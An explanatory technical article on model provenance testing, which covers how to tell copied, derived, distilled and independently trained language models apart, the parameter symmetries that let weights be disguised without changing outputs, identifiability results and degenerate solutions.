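# Detecting stolen and distilled AI models when their weights are not unique

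## Copying, deriving, distilling and training independently

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. Training a large language model takes enormous amounts of text and computing power, but anyone who has its weights can duplicate it by copying a file. Many developers publish their models' weights, and other people modify these models and republish them under new names, often without recording the source. Model provenance testing tries to determine from the models themselves whether one was derived from another.

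An investigator usually starts with two models, a source and a suspect, and wants to know how the suspect was made. Its developer may have copied the source's weights, modified a copy of them, trained a new network on the source's replies (distillation), or trained a network from scratch without taking anything from the source. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a network's function does not determine its weights. A thief can rearrange a stolen network's weights without changing any of its answers, and two developers who never exchanged anything can end up with models that answer much alike.

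### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models today are transformers, which use an embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, where each layer adds a correction *F*(*x*) to its input *x*. After the last block, an output matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

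Each block has two main layers. The attention layer lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at other positions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, its value matrix determines what information passes between them, and its output matrix writes the result back into the vector. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write the version that many current models use as

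*f*(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

where *G* and *U* are matrices with *h* rows and *d* columns, *D* has *d* rows and *h* columns, σ is a simple curve that acts on each number by itself, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The *h* intermediate numbers are the layer's hidden units. Hidden unit number 5, for example, has row 5 of *G*, row 5 of *U* and column 5 of *D*. Normalisation steps between the layers rescale the vector and usually multiply each of its entries by a learned factor.

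Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 blocks with *d* = 4,096 and *h* = 11,008, so its feed-forward layers have about 4.3 billion weights.

Random initialisation fills the matrices with random numbers before training. Training then adjusts these numbers in many small steps to improve the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues treat training as a function *A* that maps the starting weights θ⁰ to the final weights θ = *A*(θ⁰). Everything else about training, including the data and their order, is part of *A*. Fine-tuning can be described the same way, with θ⁰ as the weights of an already trained model.

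### The four relations

A **copied** model has the source's own weights, either untouched or rearranged in a way that leaves every output the same.

A **derived** model started from the source's weights, which its developer then changed, for example by fine-tuning the model, pruning it (removing some of its weights, units or layers), quantising it (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging it with another model. A model counts as derived however much later training it received. Llemma, a mathematics model, is derived from Llama 2 even though it went through a further 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 received.

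A **distilled** model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another model (the teacher). Those outputs can be text or the teacher's full probability distribution for each token.

An **independently trained** model started from its own random weights and took none from the other model.

These definitions cover two separate questions, where the weights started and what the model learned from. A student trained from fresh random weights is distilled from its teacher, but its weights are independent of the teacher's. A result of "unrelated" from a test on weights therefore does not show whether one model was distilled from the other. Researchers disagree about whether to call a distilled student with fresh weights independent. Zhu and colleagues do, as do Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, but Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*,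 count unauthorised distillation as one way of deriving a model.

Thakur and Khoury tested a similarity score on small language models of about 30 million weights. The score compares products of weight matrices and runs from near 0 for unrelated models to 1 for identical ones. Fine-tuned descendants averaged 0.980 and pruned ones 0.937. Distilled students averaged 0.002, no higher than the 0.003 for models with no connection. The distillation was mild, because the students agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did. Still, one would expect a low score for any student that began from fresh weights.

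### Hard cases

Suppose two companies each fine-tune Llama 2 and publish the results. Neither took anything from the other, but their models are not independent because they share a starting point. Zhu and colleagues count such siblings as related, and say their tests cannot distinguish them from a parent and its child. Thakur and Khoury's score has the same limit, since it is the same whichever model is older. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), tests that compare two models by their outputs also cannot show which descends from the other, although a method called MoTHer recovers directed family trees from weights. The distinction between a sibling and a child matters to an accused developer because "we both started from Llama 2" may be a complete defence.

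Models that handle both images and text often share an ancestor in only one of their parts. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both use the language model Qwen3-8B. Huang and colleagues treat the two as independently trained, so they count it as a confusion when HuRef, an older method that compares weights, gives them a similarity of 0.97. Under the definitions above, this is not a confusion, because the language parts have a common ancestor. Published error rates depend on which pairs the experimenters labelled as unrelated, so those labels are worth checking.

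A pruned model can differ from its source in shape. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 blocks and 8,192 hidden units per feed-forward layer, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks and 14,336 hidden units. The smaller model is still a derived model because its weights began as a selection from the larger model's. Zhu and colleagues matched its blocks to particular blocks of the larger model.

Merging makes derivation a matter of degree. The simplest merge is a weighted average, *w* times one model's weights plus (1 − *w*) times another's, so the result has two parents. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), calls a model derived if it inherits "a substantial portion" of another's learned weights, but does not give a number for "substantial". Thakur and Khoury set the threshold at *w* = 0.5 in their experiments. For transplants of whole blocks from one 16-block network into another, they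 required eight blocks. Any such threshold is a convention, so it is often more useful to ask which parts of a model are derived. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, took some of its layers from the open model Mistral 7B and others from elsewhere.

A student can also start from its teacher's own weights. According to Meta's model card for Llama 3.2, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the company pruned Llama 3.1 8B and then recovered the lost performance through distillation, using the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets. Llama 3.2 3B is thus both derived and distilled from the 8B model, but only distilled from the 70B one. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model are derived from other companies' models, since they started with Qwen or Llama weights and were trained on text from R1. Whether a Qwen-based one "comes from" Qwen or DeepSeek depends on whether the question is about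 its initial weights or its training text.

The last hard case is two models that share only their training data, which makes them independent by definition. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset from different random starts, and their tests on the weights found no link. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared the 20 tokens that each model favoured as the next one, read off near the end of the network. The overlap averaged 0.48 for models trained on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tunes and their bases, and 0.22 for pairs with no documented relation. The first two averages are based on three pairs each, and they fall to 0.35 and 0.33 after a correction for overlap unrelated to the prompt. Even so, an investigator who sees only outputs could easily mistake shared data for shared weights.

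### Relation and wrongdoing

None of these relations is an offence in itself. The Llama 3.2 licence allows anyone to modify the model and distribute the result if they pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". It also allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out need separate permission from Meta. A fine-tune that meets these conditions and one that ignores them could have the same weights, so no test on the models could show which one is lawful.

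The same separation applies to closed models. Anthropic, for example, alleges that other developers distilled its Claude models without permission. Whether they distilled Claude is a factual question about training, while whether they had permission depends on contracts and law. Thakur and Khoury warn that a similarity score is not a legal determination and does not by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing.

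### What the investigator can see

With white-box access, which is normal for openly published models, the investigator can read the suspect model's weights and observe its internal activity as it runs. With black-box access, the investigator can only send queries and read the replies. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reduces the black-box procedure to choosing a set of queries, collecting the replies, and applying a decision rule to them.

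Some black-box services return token probabilities along with the text, and others return only text. Probabilities provide far more information per query, because they show how the model ranked the alternatives as well as which token it chose. Owners have full access to their own model, so they can run the suspect model's text through it and get the probability of each token. Huang and colleagues base their distillation test on this idea, so it needs only text from the suspect.

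Black-box evidence is generally weaker than evidence from weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to outputs being more random and less stable. A company can also change a model's replies without changing its weights, for example by adding standing instructions (a system prompt) or retrieved documents to its input. Shao and colleagues list both among the ordinary deployment steps that a test must withstand.

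Most tests use an intrinsic fingerprint, a feature the model has without anyone adding it for identification. An owner can instead plant a mark, but only before releasing the model. The mark can be a trigger fingerprint, which is a secret prompt and reply trained into the model, or a watermark, which is a statistical signal placed in the model's weights or in the text it generates.

### The statistical terms

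A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. Here it is usually that the two models are independent, which Zhu and colleagues write as θ₁ ⊥ θ₂. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the models are independent. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of some connection between the weights, but it does not establish whether that connection is copying, descent or a common ancestor.

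If the null hypothesis is true, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, and four tests at each of four stages of training gave sixteen p-values, from 0.027 to 0.93. One fell below the customary threshold of 0.05, close to the 0.8 expected by chance. An investigator who ran only that test at that stage might have announced a match.

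The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly flags as related. The true-positive rate is the share of related models that it correctly flags. Lowering the threshold for a match raises both. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a search through 1,000 unrelated models would wrongly flag about ten. Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

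The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, is a common summary of a test's performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. A test with a fairly high AUC can still miss most related pairs when the false-positive rate must be low. On 64 distilled models, the distillation test of Huang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.85 but caught only about a third of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. They also tried seven older fingerprinting methods on the same models, four that read the model's internals and three that used only outputs, and all had an AUC of about 0.5.

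The table below shows which kind of test could apply to each relation. An investigator with access to the weights can also run the model and use the tests in the other two columns.

| Relation | Weights | Token probabilities | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | File comparison if nothing has changed; otherwise weight comparison | Comparison of probabilities on the same prompts | Comparison of replies; trigger fingerprint |
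| Derived | Weight comparison; weight watermark | Comparison of probabilities, set against unrelated models | Comparison of replies; trigger fingerprint |
| Distilled, from fresh weights | Weight comparison finds no link | Comparison of the student's probabilities with the teacher's | Teacher's confidence in the student's text; traces of an output watermark |
| Independently trained | No positive test; weight comparison finds no link | No positive test; shared data can imitate a link | No positive test; shared data can imitate a link |

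## Parameter symmetries: different weights, the same function

A thief who wants to disguise a stolen model has many changes to choose from. Write *f*(*x*; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input *x*. Two weight settings θ and θ′ are functionally equivalent if

*f*(*x*; θ) = *f*(*x*; θ′) for every input *x*.

A network design is non-identifiable if different weight settings can compute the same function. Someone who can only send queries then cannot tell which of these settings produced the replies.

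Some transformations of a network's weights preserve its function only for particular weights, while parameter symmetries do so for any weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a parameter symmetry as a group of transformations *g* of the weights such that *f*(*x*; *g*·θ) = *f*(*x*; θ) for every *g*, θ and *x*. "Group" means that undoing a transformation, or applying several in a row, gives another transformation in the same set. A thief can therefore combine all of a network's symmetries into a single transformation that disguises the stolen weights.

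### A network with four weights

A network with one input, one output and two hidden units is enough to show the problem:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁·ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *a*₂·ReLU(*w*₂*x*)

ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Take two settings of the four weights:

| Setting | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *a*₁ | *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

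When *x* is positive, only the unit with a positive *w* is active. Setting A gives 3 · *x* and setting B gives 1 · 3*x*, which are equal. When *x* is negative, A gives 1 · (−2*x*) and B gives 2 · (−*x*), which are also equal, so the two settings are functionally equivalent.

Comparing the weights directly shows no resemblance. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Here the sum is 1·(−1) + (−2)·3 + 3·2 + 1·1 = −1 − 6 + 6 + 1 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers would also score close to 0.

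Two steps turn A into B. The first swaps the units, which changes (1, −2, 3, 1) into (−2, 1, 1, 3). This does not affect the output because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. The second step rescales each unit. For any positive *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c*·ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a unit's incoming weight by *c* and dividing its outgoing weight by *c* does not change its contribution to the output. With *c* = ½, the first unit's weights go from (−2, 1) to (−1, 2). With *c* = 3, the second unit's weights go from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The result is setting B, (−1, 3, 2, 1).

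Neither step can change a unit's product *a*·*w* or the sign of its *w*. In both settings, the unit with positive *w* has the product 3 and the unit with negative *w* has the product −2. These products and signs determine the function, which is *f*(*x*) = 3·ReLU(*x*) + 2·ReLU(−*x*). An investigator who matched the units and then compared their products would see that A and B are the same network.

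Infinitely many other settings compute the same function, since (*c*₁, −2*c*₂, 3/*c*₁, 1/*c*₂) and its swapped version do so for any positive *c*₁ and *c*₂. With both factors at 10, the swapped version is (−20, 10, 0.1, 0.3). Its cosine similarity to A is −0.45, which is lower than one would expect from an unrelated network.

The permitted rescalings depend on the curve that the hidden units apply. Tanh, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, has the property tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), so the only rescaling a tanh unit allows is a sign flip of its incoming and outgoing weights. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that reordering the units accounts for every equivalence in a plain feed-forward network. The ReLU example contradicts this, because reordering alone cannot turn A into B.

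### Feed-forward layers

The feed-forward layer of a transformer, *f*(*x*) = *D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*), is also a sum over hidden units, so reordering the units doesn't change its output. Anyone can reorder them by rearranging the rows of *G*, the rows of *U* and the columns of *D* in the same way. A layer with *h* hidden units has *h*! orderings. In Llama 2 7B, *h* = 11,008, so *h*! has about 39,700 digits, and each of the 32 blocks can have its own ordering.

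This gated design also allows some rescaling. The formula is linear in row *i* of *U*, so multiplying that row by any nonzero number and dividing column *i* of *D* by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The rows of *G* cannot be rescaled this way in Llama models, because their σ is a smooth curve that does not scale the way ReLU does.

More general mixing of the hidden units does not preserve the function, because σ acts on each unit separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at lower precision, notes that one can rotate the hidden values just before *D* and build the reverse rotation into *D*, but no change to the earlier weights can produce the first rotation.

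### Attention layers

An attention layer has several parallel heads, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so their order is arbitrary. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads per block, which gives about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings.

The freedom inside a head is much greater. Leaving position aside for the moment, the score that determines how strongly a vector *x* draws on a vector *y* is

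(*Qx*)·(*Ky*) = *x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Ky*

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Only the product *Q*ᵀ*K* matters. Take any invertible matrix *M*, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, and replace *Q* with *MQ* and *K* with (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*K*. The two changes cancel in the product. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through *OV*, so for any invertible *N* one can replace *V* with *NV* and *O* with *ON*⁻¹. In effect, each head can use any coordinate system for its internal vectors.

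In Llama 2 7B these internal vectors have 128 entries, so for every head a thief can choose the 16,384 numbers in *N* almost freely. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) allows any invertible change between value and output but only rotations and reflections between query and key, because it applies the same matrix to both *Q* and *K*. With a separate, compensating matrix for *K*, any invertible change works there as well.

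Another symmetry comes from softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every row of the model's final output matrix therefore shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some models also add a constant vector, the key bias, to every key. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, note that one can shift this vector arbitrarily because doing so adds the same amount to all the scores that softmax compares.

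### How position encoding limits the query and key matrices

The formula for the score ignores where the tokens stand in the text. The original transformer added a position signal to the input vectors, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves the symmetries of an attention layer as they were. Llama and many later models use rotary position encoding instead. It divides each query and key vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. The score becomes

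(*Qx*)ᵀ*R*(*Ky*)

where the rotation *R* depends on the distance between the two tokens. The matrix *M* and its inverse now have *R* between them, and they cancel only if *M*ᵀ*R* = *RM*ᵀ for every distance.

This can fail in a head with a single coordinate pair. Let the query be (1, 0), the key (0, 1) and *R* a quarter turn, which takes the key to (−1, 0). The score is −1. Let *M* double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key. The query becomes (2, 0), the key is still (0, 1), and the score is −2. For two tokens at the same position, where *R* does nothing, the score is 0 with or without *M*, so whether *M* changes the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

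Rotary encoding still allows each coordinate pair to be rotated by any angle and rescaled in the query, with the same rotation and the inverse rescaling in the key, which leaves two free parameters per pair. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reaches the same result and adds that there would be more freedom if the encoding rotated two pairs at the same speed. For a head of Llama 2 7B, rotary encoding reduces the free parameters between query and key from 16,384 to 128. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom because the encoding does not rotate values.

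*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for recognising derived models by their weights. It also analyses what a thief could do to a model with rotary encoding. Its Theorem 4.4 divides the possible changes to *Q* and *K* into those that compensate for a change in the input vectors and those that leave the rotary calculation intact. It lists only rotations as the second kind, but a thief could also multiply one pair of query coordinates by 10 and divide the matching key coordinates by 10.

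Grouped-query attention, which many recent models use, reduces the freedom further because several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* points out that all heads in a group must use the same rotation between value and output. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 key–value heads, so each block allows 8 independent choices of *N* instead of 32.

### The residual stream

The residual stream is the vector that passes from block to block, with each layer adding its correction. The whole model shares its coordinates, so any change to them must be consistent everywhere. Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a program that reads a model's code and determines which rows and columns must move together. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, it finds 301 sets of coordinates, each of which can be reordered independently of the others. One is the residual stream,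 and the other 300 each belong to a single head or feed-forward layer.

Suppose a thief picks an invertible *d* × *d* matrix *T*. The thief replaces every token's embedding *e* with *Te*, multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream (*O* and *D*) by *T* on the left, and multiplies every matrix that reads from it (*Q*, *K*, *V*, *G*, *U* and the final output matrix) by *T*⁻¹ on the right. Wherever the stream used to hold *x*, it now holds *Tx*. Skip connections preserve this relationship because *T*(*x* + *F*(*x*)) = *Tx* + *TF*(*x*). Without normalisation, any invertible *T* would leave the model's function unchanged.

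Llama and many other models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by its own learned gain. Both steps restrict *T*. The division depends on the vector's length, so *T* must preserve lengths up to a common factor. That leaves rotations and reflections, possibly combined with a uniform scaling.

RMSNorm's gains further restrict which changes preserve the model's function. If two coordinates have gains of 1 and 3 and the thief rotates them by 45 degrees, the model would have to multiply by a matrix with 2s on the diagonal and −1s off it to reproduce the old result in the new coordinates. The rotation fails because gains can only supply the diagonal. In their Theorem 4.3, Zeng and colleagues prove that scaling by a constant, reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs all pass through RMSNorm if the thief adjusts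 the gains to match, and they show that other changes generally do not.

This result no longer applies if the gains are moved into the matrices that follow. RMSNorm's output goes straight into matrices such as *Q* and *K*, so anyone can multiply the columns of those matrices by the gains and then set every gain to 1 without changing what the model computes. With equal gains, RMSNorm allows any rotation or reflection of the stream, including the 45-degree rotation. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, relies on this when it describes RMSNorm as commuting with such changes. Tran, Bui and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Theus and others with identifying the symmetry, and add that models with LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average, need another rewriting step first.

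Theorem 4.3 therefore applies to a thief who leaves the gains where they are. That matters for detection because the AWM method undoes reorderings, sign flips and scaling of the stream, but not a general rotation. But in some models, which use a single matrix for both the token embeddings and the final output, absorbing the last gains would make the embedding and output matrices differ. The thief would then have to store a second matrix, which anyone inspecting the files could notice.

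The rows of the embedding matrix are harder to disguise than its columns, because each row corresponds to the same token however the thief rotates the residual stream. Zeng and colleagues therefore leave row mixing out of their analysis.

The table lists the changes that apply to Llama 2 7B. The entries in the third column hold if a thief makes only the change in that row. The last column shows how many numbers the thief could vary continuously across the whole model.

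| Part of the model | Change that preserves the output | What stays fixed | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | Any order; opposite rescaling of a row of *U* and a column of *D* | Each unit's row of *G*, and the product of its *U* row and *D* column | 352,256 |
| Attention heads | Any order | Each head's matrix products | None |
| Query and key | Rotation and opposite rescaling of each coordinate pair | *Q*ᵀ*RK* at every distance | 131,072 |
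| Value and output | Any invertible *N* | *OV* | 16,777,216 |
| RMSNorm gains | Moving a factor from a gain into the matrices that follow | The gain times the matching columns | 266,240 |
| Residual stream | Any rotation or reflection, once the gains are equal | Angles between token embeddings | 8,386,560 |
| Final output matrix | Adding one vector to every row | Differences between rows | 4,096 |

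The total is about 26 million, or 0.4% of the model's 6.7 billion weights. Despite this small share, a disguised copy can look very different from the original. A single random rotation of the residual stream changes practically every entry of every large matrix and brings the cosine similarity between the old and new matrices close to zero.

These symmetries are exact in algebra but can be slightly inexact on a computer. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A rearranged copy may therefore give very slightly different probabilities from its source.

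### Do equal functions imply equivalent weights?

Two weight settings related by a symmetry compute the same function. The converse holds in the four-weight network for functions that are nonzero on both sides of zero, like the one above: any two settings that compute the same such function differ only by known symmetries. This is because such a function needs one unit with positive *w* and one with negative *w*, and its two slopes then determine both products.

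Other functions of the same network are exceptions. The settings (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), (1, 1, 0.3, 0.7) and (1, −5, 1, 0) all compute ReLU(*x*), but swapping and rescaling units cannot turn one into another. In the first two settings, both units compute the same value, so their outgoing weights can be any pair that sums to 1. In the third, the second unit has no effect, so its incoming weight can be anything. Theorems on identifiability exclude networks with duplicate or idle units for this reason. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition for layered networks. A weight setting is identifiable if one can reach every equivalent setting by transforming the output of each layer and undoing the transformation at the input of the next.

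**Tanh networks.** In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no removable units compute the same function, their weights are the same up to the order of the units and sign flips. Such a network with *h* hidden units therefore has exactly 2ʰ·*h*! equivalent weight settings, and no continuous path of equivalent settings connects them. Shahverdi and colleagues also consider the question settled for deeper tanh networks, citing later work by Vlačić and Bölcskei.

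Only partial results exist for ReLU networks. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert studied networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose only equivalents are its own reorderings and rescalings. This proves that no further symmetry works for all weights, but it does not show that a typical trained network is identifiable.

No such theorem could cover almost all deep ReLU networks. From the second hidden layer on, each unit receives only the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If all its incoming weights are negative and its bias is not positive, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights, or any change to its outgoing ones, then leave the network's function the same. Such settings fill a whole region of weight space, whereas the exceptions among tanh networks make up a negligible share of it.

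A pair of units can also pass a signal through unchanged, because ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*. Two such pairs can compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ directly, or as (2*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁, and no reordering or rescaling turns one version into the other. The same is true of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Shahverdi and colleagues found signs of such pairs in small networks trained to reproduce their input images. With GELU units, many of the 64 first-layer filters had a negated copy in the same layer. They attribute this to the task, since a network can do well at it by passing its input straight through. Training can therefore lead to weight settings that identifiability theorems have to exclude.

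**A single attention layer.** The symmetries of a single attention layer are essentially all known. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that two multi-head attention layers without position encoding compute the same function only if reordering the heads and applying invertible changes *M* and *N* within each head turns one layer into the other. The theorem requires that the products *Q*ᵀ*K* and *OV* have the highest rank their shapes allow, and that no two heads in a layer have the same *Q*ᵀ*K*. Randomly chosen weights satisfy both conditions almost surely.

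The paper first shows that heads with different *Q*ᵀ*K* cannot cancel each other out. The proof then subtracts one layer from the other. If the two compute the same function, the first layer's heads and the second's negated heads together form one large attention layer whose output is always zero. Each head must therefore have a partner in the other layer with the same *Q*ᵀ*K* and the same *OV*, and *M* and *N* follow by standard algebra.

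Tran, Bui and colleagues extended the result to rotary encoding, where the scaled rotations of coordinate pairs are the only changes to the query weights that a matching change to the key weights can cancel. In principle, an investigator could use such a theorem with a finite number of inputs. According to *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), a number of well-chosen inputs proportional to the vector width times the number of heads is enough to identify the function of a multi-head attention layer. That analysis leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation.

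**Deep attention networks.** In 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues still described identifiability for deep networks with softmax attention as an open problem. That October, *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proved identifiability for a simplified case, a stack of single-head attention layers with no skip connections or feed-forward layers, where every token can attend to every other. For all but a negligible set of weights, the function determines the combined effect of all the value matrices and, for each layer, the product of the query and key matrices as seen from the input. The only remaining freedom is the kind that *M* and *N* describe.

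Konda's argument uses input tokens that are almost identical, with a small spread ε between them. A layer that receives tokens with spread δ shifts their average by order δ² and shrinks their spread to order δ³. The first layer therefore affects the average at order ε², the second at ε⁶, the third at ε¹⁸ and the fourth at ε⁵⁴. Because these orders are so far apart, one can work out the first layer, subtract its effect exactly and move on to the next.

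The theorem is of little practical help because a layer's effect can be too small to detect. With a spread of 0.1, the fourth layer's effect is of order 10⁻⁵⁴, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. In one test, Konda assumed every weight was known except one number in the last layer, and estimated that number from one output with random noise. When the noise rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷, the typical error grew from 0.5% to 131% of the true value. These calculations concern networks with very small query and key matrices, and Konda leaves open how common such weak effects are in trained models.

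Some weights in such a stack cannot be recovered even with perfect precision. If one layer attends equally to all tokens, its outputs are identical at every position. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector whatever the attention scores are, so the query and key matrices of all later layers can take any values without changing the output.

The question is still open for the transformers used in practice. Konda's proof does not extend to multiple heads per layer, skip connections or the masks that block attention to later tokens. Skip connections also create their own exceptions. For example, a block that adds nothing to the residual stream could sit at any depth. Tran, Bui and colleagues say they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, so the table above may be missing some.

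This gap matters only when an investigator fails to find a reordering and a set of matrices that turn the suspect's weights into the source's. The suspect could then still be a copy under a symmetry that nobody has described. If the investigator does find them, the match needs no theorem to support it. The theorems also assume that the two models agree exactly on every input. A single step of fine-tuning ends that agreement, and the theorems do not cover the far larger set of weights that compute almost the same function.

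## Degenerate solutions and the convergence of independent models

A degenerate solution is a setting of a network's weights that can be changed in some directions with little or no effect on what the network does. Unlike a parameter symmetry, this freedom depends on the particular values of the weights. A thief can disguise a stolen model by changing its weights along these directions, and no symmetry can undo the change. Independently trained models can also come to resemble each other, which can make an innocent developer look guilty.

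### Duplicated, idle and low-rank parts

Consider a network with two tanh units:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₁·tanh(*w*₁*x*) + *a*₂·tanh(*w*₂*x*)

If *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 2 and neither outgoing weight is zero, any small change to the weights alters the function. If both incoming weights are 1, only the sum *a*₁ + *a*₂ matters, as with the duplicated ReLU units described earlier. The outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) both give tanh(*x*), as does every setting on the line between them. Matching the units and comparing their products *a*·*w* exposed the disguised ReLU network, but that method fails here because the products are 0.5 and 0.5 in one setting and 0.9 and 0.1 in the other. The investigator would first have to merge the duplicates.

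The network also computes tanh(*x*) when one unit is idle, as with *w*₁ = 1, *a*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 5 and *a*₂ = 0. Zhao and colleagues describe functional dimension, which counts the independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. It is 4 for the network with incoming weights 1 and 2. For tanh(*x*), it is 3 at the idle setting and 2 at the duplicated ones, provided both outgoing weights are nonzero. Functional dimension therefore depends on the weights as well as the function.

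A spare unit can connect the different orderings of a layer without changing the output. The spare unit is idle at first, and its incoming weight can change until it duplicates unit 1. Unit 1's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the duplicate, which leaves unit 1 idle and able to replace unit 2 in the same way. Repeating these steps can put the units in any order. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Şimşek and others that one extra unit per layer joins all the reorderings of a minimal tanh network into a single connected set.

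Transformers offer similar freedom. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) that an attention head can be split into two in any proportion. Both new heads keep the original query and key matrices, but one produces a share α of the original output and the other produces 1 − α. A thief could use this to add heads to a stolen model, which would change the shape of its matrices but not the model's outputs.

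Low-rank matrices also let a thief change weights without changing the model's outputs. Suppose the value matrix of one head in Llama 2 7B produced vectors that filled only 100 of the head's 128 dimensions. The output matrix's effect on the other 28 would never matter, so a thief could choose 28 × 4,096 = 114,688 numbers freely. If the vectors had small components in those 28 dimensions instead of none, changing the numbers would have a small effect. Some other changes go unnoticed only because the test inputs don't reveal them. For example, altering a rare token's embedding has no effect on prompts that don't contain that token.

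### The learning coefficient

Training tries to reduce a network's loss, which is its average error on the data. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures degeneracy by how many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. Let *w*\* be a local minimum of the loss *L*, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than *L*(*w*\*) + ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt Watanabe's result to a single minimum. As ε approaches zero,

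*V*(ε) ≈ *c*·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(*m*−1)

where *c* is a positive constant and *m* is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When *m* = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so a small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly and many nearby settings perform almost as well.

In a regular statistical model, each function corresponds to only one weight setting, and the loss curves upwards from its minimum in every direction. For such a model with *d* weights, λ is *d*/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning that they break these conditions, and their λ can be much lower.

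In the tanh network, suppose the correct function is tanh(*x*) and both incoming weights are fixed at 1. The squared error is proportional to (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)², so the values of *a*₁ and *a*₂ with error below ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. This gives λ = 1/2, whereas a regular model with two weights has λ = 1.

If the incoming weights can also vary, λ is 5/4 at a duplicated setting, compared with 2 for a regular model with four weights. Two of the four directions are regular and contribute 1/2 each. The third runs along the line of equivalent settings and contributes nothing. The fourth moves the two incoming weights apart by *s* while keeping their average, weighted by the outgoing weights, fixed. This changes the output by order *s*² and the squared error by order *s*⁴, so it contributes 1/4. At the idle setting, which computes the same function, λ is 3/2.

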